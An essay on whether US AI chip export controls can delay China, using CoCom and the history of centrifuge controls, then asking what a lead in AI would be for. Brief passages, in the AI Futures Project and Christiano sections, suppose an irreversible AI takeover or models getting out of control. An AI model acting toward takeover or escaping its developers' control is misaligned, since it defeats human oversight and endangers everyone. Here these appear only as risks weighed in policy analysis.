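The AI chip controls are only four years old, too new to show much about how long export controls can delay a rival. Two other sets of controls have longer records. From the early 1950s Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and since 1954 the United States has tried to keep other countries from getting the centrifuges that enrich uranium for bombs. Some restricted technology got through both sets of controls. The Soviet Union stayed five to ten years behind in computing, though the controls were only part of the reason. The centrifuge controls seem to have delayed some countries by several years and others very little.

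### CoCom and the doctrine of lead time

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was an informal arrangement between Japan and every NATO member except Iceland. Its members kept common lists of goods they would not sell to Communist countries without one another's approval. The three lists covered weapons, nuclear items, and "dual-use" goods such as computers, which have both civilian and military uses.

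The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, gives the objective of these controls as protecting American lead time. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led the Pentagon task force, which accepted that "some undesirable technology flow would occur". It wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly so that they could concentrate on the few dangerous ones.

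Bucy's task force called lead time perishable. The leading country has to work out each improvement itself, while the follower can also use whatever leaks from the leader. If the follower starts six years behind and makes 15 months of progress for every 12 the leader makes, it catches up in 24 years. If the leader sells it a factory that moves it forward three years, it catches up in 12 years.

The task force concluded that when two countries are on the same path of small improvements, the gap between them narrows regardless of export controls. In that case, it advised officials to compare what the buyer would gain from a sale with what it would soon have without it. It recommended outright refusal only when the technology would be a "revolutionary" advance for the buyer. A breakthrough is easier to protect because few people understand it at first. Washington's current practice of licensing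 the older H200 while barring Blackwell chips roughly follows this advice.

The Defense Science Board also ranked 17 ways technology moves between countries. Complete factories that a seller builds and hands over came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching. Sales of finished products came near the bottom, because taking a product apart rarely shows how to make it. Once a buyer has learned how to make something, it keeps that knowledge and can build later advances on it. The task force also gave priority to "keystone" equipment, the one specialised machine that completes a production line.

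### What the Soviet Union got anyway

Eleven years later, a panel of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the controls with access to classified intelligence. Its report, *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), describes CoCom's aim as "to deny or at least to delay" Soviet access to the best Western technology. The panel judged that the Soviet Union was about five to ten years behind in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be closing the gap. The CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* reports that Western experts on information technology generally put the Soviet lag at five to ten years "or more".

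The lag persisted despite very large leaks. In 1981 a KGB officer with the code name Farewell gave French intelligence the Soviet Union's records of what it was trying to get from the West. According to the study's chapter on intelligence, *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests for hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, about half the total. Export controls covered roughly 70 per cent of the items they obtained. That share was much the same from 1981 to 1985, although the West had tightened its controls. The panel warned that the officials who wrote the records may have exaggerated their success.

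Espionage was the Soviet Union's most valuable channel for getting Western technology, and export controls do little to stop it. Smuggling came second. Richard Mueller, a West German, reportedly had more than 75 companies working for his smuggling network at one point. In late 1983 he tried to send the Soviet Union seven VAX computers, which engineers could use to design chips, through front companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the shipment, but some of it got through.

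The National Academies panel thought that losing a few units of most products mattered little, because Soviet factories usually could not copy them. Machines that make other things were the exception. At about the time of the VAX shipment, the Soviet Union bought several precision milling machines from Japan's Toshiba Machine, with control systems from Norway's Kongsberg. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a follow-up study, says that Soviet shipyards used them to mass-produce quieter propellers, which made submarines much harder to track. The lasting damage done by so few machines is consistent with Bucy's idea of keystone equipment.

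Controls that leaked this much would fail the denial standard, but the evidence is more favourable under the cost standard. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another chapter of the 1987 study, reports intelligence estimates that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for technology they obtained illegally and met only about a third of their requirements each year. If every unmet request had the same one-in-three chance of being met each year, the average wait would be three years. Some of those requests were for military secrets that no company would have sold at any price, so the controls did not cause all the waiting. The panel concluded that the controls slowed Soviet buyers and raised their costs but rarely stopped them completely. It did not know how much the delays had held up Soviet weapons.

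### How much of the Soviet lag the controls explain

The Soviet system would have produced a lag even without export controls. Secrecy isolated institutes, and factory managers ignored orders to innovate because they feared missing their short-term quotas. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* also cites disputes between ministries, very poor customer support and officials' worry that computers could help opponents of the regime. The agency gave similar reasons for the lag in microelectronics. The National Academies panel suspected that copying Western machines had kept the Soviets behind, because the machines were generally out of date by the time engineers had copied them.

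The weapons the Soviet military fielded were often as modern as the West's, even though the West guarded military technology at least as closely as civilian computers. If export controls had been the main cause of the Soviet lag in civilian computers, Soviet weapons should have been years behind too. The military had priority for the best scientists and equipment, which suggests that Soviet priorities and institutions were the larger cause of the lag. The comparison is imperfect because spies concentrated on military secrets and the Soviet Union had long experience of building weapons.

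No source quantifies the delay CoCom caused. It can't have been more than the whole lag of five to ten years, and the evidence about the Soviet system suggests it was much less. A delay of a few months or of two or three years would be consistent with the panel's findings.

The West used only part of whatever time it gained. Its companies kept innovating, which the panel considered essential to staying ahead, but the technology in its military hardware often lagged behind what was already on sale to civilians. The panel noted that slow American procurement, rather than failed export controls, may explain why some Soviet weapons looked so modern by comparison.

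The controls were also expensive. A 1985 Defense Department study examined 79 important proposed sales, most of which Washington had refused. It estimated that approving them would have saved the Soviets $0.5 billion to $1 billion a year, and that NATO would have had to spend about as much in response. The NAS panel doubted these figures, partly because the study assumed that a refused buyer never got the technology elsewhere. The panel itself estimated that the controls cost the United States at least $9 billion a year, according to *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*.

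Taken at face value, these numbers mean the controls were worthwhile only if Washington valued a dollar of Soviet loss at roughly 8 to 17 dollars of its own. That understates the controls' value, since 79 cases can't represent all their benefits. The waste was in licensing. Ninety per cent of licence applications were for exports to non-Communist countries, and about two-thirds were for goods so ordinary that CoCom members could ship them to China without one another's approval. The panel wanted shorter control lists and better enforcement of what remained.

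CoCom's effect ended at different times for different goods. By the late 1980s, companies in Taiwan and South Korea were making complete personal computers, which the Soviet Union could buy legally, and CoCom stopped controlling most personal computers in 1990. In more advanced technology, the National Academies still put the Soviet lag at five to ten years or more in 1990, with the United States ahead in 15 of 20 military-related fields, up from 13 in 1986. The Soviet Union broke up the following year, and CoCom's members dissolved the organization in 1994.

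### Centrifuges and the value of know-how

A gas centrifuge spins a uranium compound so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235, the form that can fuel a bomb. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant connects large numbers of them in a "cascade".

The United States first tried to block centrifuge sales. In 1954 it stopped a German company from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015), a research group that publishes declassified documents. American officials soon realised that a determined country might build its own. The contractor Union Carbide estimated how many years this would take in studies from 1960 and 1964, which the National Security Archive (2012) has published.

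| Type of country, with examples from 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964, with knowledge of US work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (West Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with outside help | Could not do it alone | About 9 years, with advisers and imported equipment |

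According to the 1964 estimates, keeping American know-how secret would delay an industrial country by about three years and an intermediate one by about two. These are forecasts, and the estimate for industrial countries had risen by three years since 1960. Union Carbide's own experience suggests that a good team with a good design could go much faster. No more than 15 people built a working cascade within 15 months, starting from a simple machine that the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe had helped develop as a prisoner in the Soviet Union.

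R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, believes the time for such controls has passed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing advanced beyond what a centrifuge requires. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's estimate that a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million.

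Individual programmes give Kemp's critics some support. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, in Physics Today, reports that Iran received its first blueprints and components from abroad but was still building two centrifuge plants in February 2003, more than 15 years after it had started. By the 1964 study's estimate, an intermediate country with that sort of help would have needed about seven years. Controls may account for some of the difference, because buying parts secretly is usually slow. But Iran may also have been in no great hurry, and hiding a programme from inspectors takes time even if parts are unrestricted.

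Iraq began in 1987 with an outdated, published American centrifuge design, and within about a year it was struggling to make components and run its test machines. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* recounts how a German company, H+H Metalform, then helped. By late 1988 Iraq had detailed designs of many parts and a guide to the main suppliers. It planned to make thousands of Zippe-type centrifuges but recognised that it needed extensive foreign help to do so. Iraq's dependence on that help fits the case for controls, but the controls failed to keep it out for even two years. According to an account of a talk at the Wilson Center, David Albright, who worked with the international inspectors in Iraq, gives the credit to the 1991 Gulf War instead.

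Kemp explains such cases by arguing that some governments, such as Libya's and possibly Iraq's, cannot run a research programme, and that barriers to technology make this weakness worse. Controls can therefore add years to a badly run programme but little time to a well-run one. Interdiction can matter for the same reason. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which had relied heavily on foreign suppliers, and Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Secret talks with the United States and Britain had already begun by then, so the seizure was at most one of the causes.

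Controls delayed Pakistan much less. A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a Dutch plant in the mid-1970s, and within a few years Pakistan had bought enough equipment from various suppliers to set up a secret enrichment plant. According to the National Security Archive, the United States made only a half-hearted effort to stop or slow the program because it had other Cold War priorities. Khan later passed the technology to Iran, North Korea and possibly India. His theft saved several countries years of work, and a single stolen AI model can similarly spread to any number of users.

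The technical barrier was mostly gone by the 1980s for governments that could run a competent programme, about 20 years after Union Carbide's first warning. The delay was useful mainly because governments also tried to reduce other countries' desire for nuclear weapons. The Nonproliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, but most, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks good economic and security ties with countries such as the United States explain much of that restraint.

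### What carries over to AI chips

Chipmaking is far more concentrated than either of these older industries became. Ordinary machine tools became good enough to make centrifuges, and newcomers in Asia learned to make personal computers. Only a few companies make the best AI processors, the fastest memory and the most advanced lithography machines, and nearly all of them are in the United States or places friendly to it. Controls on these companies therefore have a better chance of lasting than CoCom's controls on computers did.

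The 1987 panel thought an absolute embargo was possible only for very expensive, scarce items such as supercomputers. Nvidia, by contrast, makes millions of AI chips a year and distributes them through many intermediaries. The United States has long claimed legal authority over foreign companies that resell American goods, but the National Academies found that about 90 per cent of requests for permission to resell, by value, came from American companies and their affiliates. Independent foreign resellers mostly ignored the rule or had never heard of it. The smuggling cases of 2026 suggest that this weakness persists.

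AI chips are easier to control than the items that did the most damage in the past, because buyers need them in large numbers. The Soviet navy needed a few milling machines, and Khan needed one set of drawings. In 1980 the Soviet Union set aside substantially more than $1 billion for acquiring Western technology and documents of every kind. Each $1 billion is about $4 billion in today's money, which would buy about 10,700 B300 chips at December's black-market price of $3 million a server. Twice that many would be enough for some serious training but still far too few to supply a national AI industry.

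The quantity of materials and parts needed also limited centrifuge programmes when countries tried to expand them, since a country may know how to build something and still be short of one part. *A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment*, by Bistline, Blum and colleagues, estimates stocks of key materials and components to find what might hold back a larger programme. Epoch AI uses a similar method for Huawei, working out how many chips the company can make from the memory it can get.

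Chips also lose their value much faster than centrifuges or milling machines. A centrifuge that arrives five years late enriches uranium just as well. If computing performance per dollar doubles every two years, a rival that can buy only five-year-old chips gets less than a fifth of the computing performance that the same money would buy in new chips. With ten-year-old chips, it gets about 3 per cent. Bucy's task force expected export controls to be most effective at slowing the flow of fast-changing technologies, and few change faster than AI chips. A leaked shipment of chips therefore does less lasting harm, but the government has to keep enforcing the controls for every new generation.

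China's industrial capacity is the main reason not to expect a Soviet-sized delay. Its AI companies compete for customers, publish much of their research and can copy a useful idea within months, and its government treats chipmaking as a priority. Few of the internal failings that explain the Soviet lag apply. In mid-2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones. Union Carbide's 1964 study estimated that secrecy would delay a highly industrial country, as China now is, by about three years. That would be a one-time delay if the technology stood still, as the basic centrifuge did, but chipmaking keeps advancing, so Chinese engineers also have to catch up with what the leaders learn in the meantime.

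## What a lead in AI is for and how long it must last

The West used only part of the time it gained from CoCom, because its armed forces were slow to adopt new technology. The United States could waste a lead over China in AI in the same way. Judging the controls by the delay they cause therefore also means asking how the United States would use the extra months.

### From a sliding scale to "as large of a lead as possible"

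Until 2022, American officials tried to stay a set distance ahead of rivals in key technologies. Sullivan (2022) described this in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* as a "sliding scale" approach, in which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said this was no longer enough for foundational technologies such as advanced processors and memory, where the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

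Under the sliding scale, officials could stop restricting an older chip once better ones came out, and they succeeded if China stayed two generations behind. The new aim has no such stopping point, because another month of lead always counts as progress, however much it costs.

The Wire China reports that officials were in a hurry to have the rules in place before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which Nvidia was about to produce in volume. But the Biden administration never fully agreed on their aim. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary whose department issued the rules, called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand".

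The sliding scale has since partly returned. According to CSIS, the 2024 ban on memory sales was meant to keep China at least two generations behind. Licensing the H200 while barring Blackwell and Rubin chips has a similar effect. In a later Foreign Affairs article, Sullivan wrote that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China.

### Anthropic's case for 12 to 24 months

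In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, when it expected AI to be transforming economies and armies. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the United States closes the gaps in its chip controls and curbs distillation, and China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese models stay only a few months behind while China puts them to use faster.

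Anthropic would profit from much of what it recommends. It wants tighter limits on the chips its Chinese competitors use, action against companies that train on its models' answers, and government help in selling American AI abroad. That is a good reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The paper cites an estimate that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. On compute alone, that would put China about 18 months behind, the middle of Anthropic's range. But Chinese developers also benefit from better methods discovered elsewhere. If both countries share a threefold efficiency gain each year, the same gap would put China less than 11 months behind, and a 24-month lead would require the United States to have 225 times as much compute as China. Anthropic's target therefore depends heavily on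 keeping Chinese developers from getting American methods and models.

Anthropic argues that more compute also produces better methods, because a company with more chips can run more experiments. That would lengthen the lead only if rivals couldn't quickly copy what the company learns.

A lead could help the United States set terms for other countries, gain a military advantage, slow down for safety or strengthen its defences before attackers catch up. How long it has to last depends on which of these the government wants.

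### Setting terms for other countries

Anthropic expects the country with the best models to shape the world's rules for AI, attract partners and gain leverage over Beijing. The American nuclear monopoly is a discouraging precedent. It lasted four years, from 1945 to 1949, twice as long as the longest lead Anthropic hopes for. Yet the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. It was working on its own bomb, and a rival that expects to catch up soon has little reason to accept terms that would keep it behind.

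Customers in other countries may be easier to win. A government that builds its services on American models may keep using them for years, so even a short lead could have a lasting effect. But in Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Chinese companies win many of these customers with cheaper, slightly less capable models. Reliable access also matters, and the export order of June 2026 showed allies that they could lose American models overnight.

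Leverage over Beijing helps with AI rules only if Washington uses it for that purpose. The Wire China reports that export controls became bargaining chips in trade negotiations during 2025, when the Trump administration reversed its ban on H20 sales in exchange for a 15 per cent cut of the revenue. The deal gave the government money, which doesn't help it set rules for AI.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Anthropic thinks such talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the researcher Ege Erdil put more weight on relations between the two countries. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence,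 meaning AI far beyond human ability, will require a global treaty, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Export controls may give the United States something to offer in such talks, but they may also make China less willing to trust it.

### Military advantage and the risk of sabotage

Anthropic says that a government could put a new AI ability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drones, into use within weeks. If so, an eight-month lead would provide more than half a year of one-sided use. Such fast deployment is most plausible for hacking, which needs little besides the model and some servers. A model that designs a better missile is less useful in the short run, because someone still has to test the missile and build a factory for it, and the lead could end before the first missile is ready.

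Hendrycks and colleagues worry about much larger advantages. An AI system that could locate every missile submarine, for example, might let one country destroy another's nuclear forces without fear of retaliation. They argue that no superpower would let a rival reach that point. The threatened country would first spy on the rival's AI projects, then secretly tamper with training runs, and if necessary attack the power and cooling systems of data centres or even fire missiles at the data centres themselves. Burying the data centres would offer limited protection, since construction could take three to five times as long and the threatened country could strike before it was finished.

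On this view, a very large lead is dangerous for the leader. Anthropic fears a very small one, because closely matched companies would feel pressure to skip safety work. Both could be right, because a small lead encourages both sides to rush, and a large one may convince the country behind that it has to act before it is too late.

History only partly supports the sabotage argument. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's enrichment programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. As far as is known, China has responded to the chip controls by smuggling, renting and making chips, and by restricting exports of critical minerals. It might act differently if it thought American AI was about to become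 decisive, because waiting would then be much riskier.

### Slowing down for safety

A country that is ahead in AI can slow down without immediately losing its lead. If American developers were eight months ahead and worked at half speed while Chinese developers kept their current pace, the Americans would keep some lead for 16 months.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes how the government could use that time. The government could require AI companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. Alternatively, it could bar companies from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research.

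The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn from American models and methods, so a halt in the United States would slow them too. *America First*, an essay on coordination between American laboratories, suggests that the laboratories might therefore be able to slow down and keep their lead, but it calls the idea speculation, and no leading country has tried it.

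How much a slowdown improves safety depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. To illustrate, the AI Futures Project supposes that going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that limits on risk could reduce this to about 40 per cent while the United States stayed ahead. For someone who puts the full-speed risk at 2 per cent, the same proportional reduction would lower it by less than one percentage point.

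Ordinary safety rules would use up very little of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would set American developers, who have a tenfold advantage in compute, back perhaps 1 or 2 per cent in the race. Losing 2 per cent of their compute would delay them by less than five days.

It is harder to know whether a leader would choose to slow down. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but they kept working after Germany surrendered and tested a bomb two months later. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan.

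American politicians have mostly treated competition with China as a reason to develop AI faster. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz arguing that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style regulation. Industry lobbyists used the race to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The United States was already ahead when Cruz and the lobbyists made these arguments.

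AI companies have not slowed down either. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. By November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was estimating that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Anthropic argues that a lead over China would reduce the pressure to neglect safety, but so far it has used its own lead to go faster.

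Part of the problem is that even with a lead over China, an American company that slows down alone may lose customers to a domestic competitor, as OpenAI might to Anthropic. A government order that bound all of them would remove that reason not to slow down, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could issue one with very little preparation. The evidence so far suggests that without such an order, companies would mostly use extra months of lead to build more capable models.

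### Strengthening defences before attackers catch up

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restricted release, called Project Glasswing, let the partners repair their software before hackers had a similar tool. Anthropic says the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs that month as in an average month of 2025.

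This is the clearest example of someone putting a lead to good use. At their 2025 pace, the developers would have needed about 20 months to fix as many bugs. The figures come from the company that sells the model, and a bug count is a poor measure of how serious the bugs were. Some of the increase may also reflect extra staff time. But even if the model accounted for only half of the increase, one month of access would have been worth ten months of ordinary work.

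The partners could use the time only because attackers didn't have an equally good model. In July, Kimi K3, made by China's Moonshot, was far behind the best American models at exploiting browser flaws. scaling01 forecast that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview about eight months after the partners got it. If the chip controls added three of those months and Firefox's developers kept up April's pace, the developers could use the extra time to make five years' worth of ordinary repairs. The real gain would be smaller, because the easiest bugs run out first.

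Repairs also have to reach users. A browser can update itself within days, but Hendrycks and colleagues note that water and power systems may run outdated software for years or even decades. Some of that software comes from companies that no longer exist. An eight-month lead could therefore protect most browser users but leave a water plant as exposed as before. Biological defences can take even longer, because scientists have to develop and test a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure.

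A stronger model will find flaws that Mythos Preview missed, so defenders need early access to each new generation. They also need to keep that access, which American allies lost during the June export order. Trying to deny a model to everyone abroad can waste the time a lead provides.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lead of a few months could become much more valuable if AI systems take over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. They suggest that even a tenfold speedup in overall progress would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

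Suppose the United States reaches that point eight months before China. By the time China gets there, American developers will have made progress that would have taken 80 months, or nearly seven years, at the old pace. If China then speeds up just as much, it will still be eight months behind, but the gap in ability will remain equal to those 80 months of earlier progress.

The delay would grow if China had too few chips to run as many AI researchers as the United States. If China's progress became only three times as fast, it would need 40 months to make the decade of progress that took the United States 12 months. It would start eight months late and finish three years behind. This is the strongest reason to think that controls on compute could turn a short lead into a long one.

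Theft could undo all of it, because if China stole the American model six months into this period, it would gain five years of ordinary progress at once. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, wants companies to stop improving their methods until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he fears China could otherwise steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and that American companies could then no longer risk slowing down, even if their own models were getting out of control. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing development while improving security could produce a larger lead when it matters most.

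The speed-up so far is much smaller than tenfold. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's report that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. At that rate, an eight-month head start allows less than 14 months of progress at the earlier pace. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think the effects of that automation are less clear. Automated researchers may, for example, run out of easy improvements or have to wait for experiments to finish.

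### Eight months in 2027 and in 2040

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

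Their forecast has changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November at less than 4 per cent. METR's underlying estimate is also rough, and METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Erdil gives only about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

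Suppose Lifland and colleagues are right, and an American company builds a decisive system in October 2027. With an eight-month lag, China follows in June 2028. If export controls account for nearly three months of that lag, China would have had its system in March without them. With AI research running at ten times its old speed, those three months would bring as much progress as two and a half years did before.

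An early date also weakens the argument that the controls backfire. The November 2026 rule limits the compute Chinese companies can rent for training in 2027, so it could affect the outcome. The money that Tencent and others move to Huawei may pay for better Chinese chips in the 2030s, but by then the most important period would be over.

If full automation comes in 2040, China has another 13 years to replace American chips. Suppose that the controls currently make compute 1.9 times as expensive for a Chinese developer, and that substitution reduces the multiple to 1.1 by 2040. The table gives the delay that the higher price causes if chips and better methods together increase the leaders' effective compute 15-fold a year, as in the earlier examples.

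| | Decisive system in 2027 | Full automation in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute in China because of the controls | 1.9 times | 1.1 times |
| Delay from the higher price | 2.8 months | 13 days |
| Time since the first controls | 5 years | 18 years |

On these assumptions, the United States would bear the costs of the controls for 18 years and be less than two weeks ahead when full automation arrived. It would still have benefited from its lead in the meantime, for example by repairing software before each new generation of hacking tools spread.

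But the delay in 2040 could also be longer than it is now. Effective compute can't grow 15-fold a year indefinitely, and a price difference causes more delay when growth is slow. If growth fell to threefold a year and Chinese compute still cost 1.9 times as much, the controls would put China seven months behind. The price difference could last that long if the controls on chipmaking machines held and China failed to develop substitutes. A government that expects full automation around 2040 should therefore care most about the machines, while one that expects it in 2027 should care most about chips and rented compute.

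No government knows which date is right, so it has to allow for both. Suppose a government values a month of delay at 100 points if decisive systems arrive before 2029, and at 5 points otherwise. Erdil gives an early date a 20 per cent chance, so the expected value of the delay is 24 points. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, and at exactly 50 per cent the expected value is 52.5 points. Their most likely dates for full automation are more than a decade apart, but this government would value delay only about twice as highly if it believed Kokotajlo instead of Erdil.

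### Being first and ever having the capability

If the harm comes from a rival being first, delay can prevent it. An American government that fears China will be the first to have a powerful hacking model needs the United States to get one early enough to repair important software before China has its own. The cost standard suits this case because the government can tolerate smuggling as long as the smuggled chips don't let China catch up before the repairs are done.

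If the harm comes from anyone ever having the capability, as with a model that can design a pandemic virus, delaying access only postpones the harm. The denial standard seems to fit this case best, but even a perfect ban on chip sales would give only temporary protection.

Suppose a ban froze a rival's stock of chips at one-seventh of what the leader used to build a dangerous model. At the slowest rate of efficiency gains that Barnett cites, threefold a year, the rival could build the same model after 21 months without any new chips. At the fastest rate, 60-fold a year, it would need less than six months.

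Keeping the capability from everyone for longer would take restrictions on research as well as chips. Barnett thinks restraining AI progress for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research, and international inspections so that each country could trust the others to comply. Export controls can't provide either, but they can make a later agreement easier to enforce by keeping chip production concentrated in a few countries.

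A delay can still prevent the harm if a defence is ready in time. If scientists needed 18 months to develop and distribute a vaccine against the virus in this example, a 21-month delay would be long enough, but a six-month delay would not.
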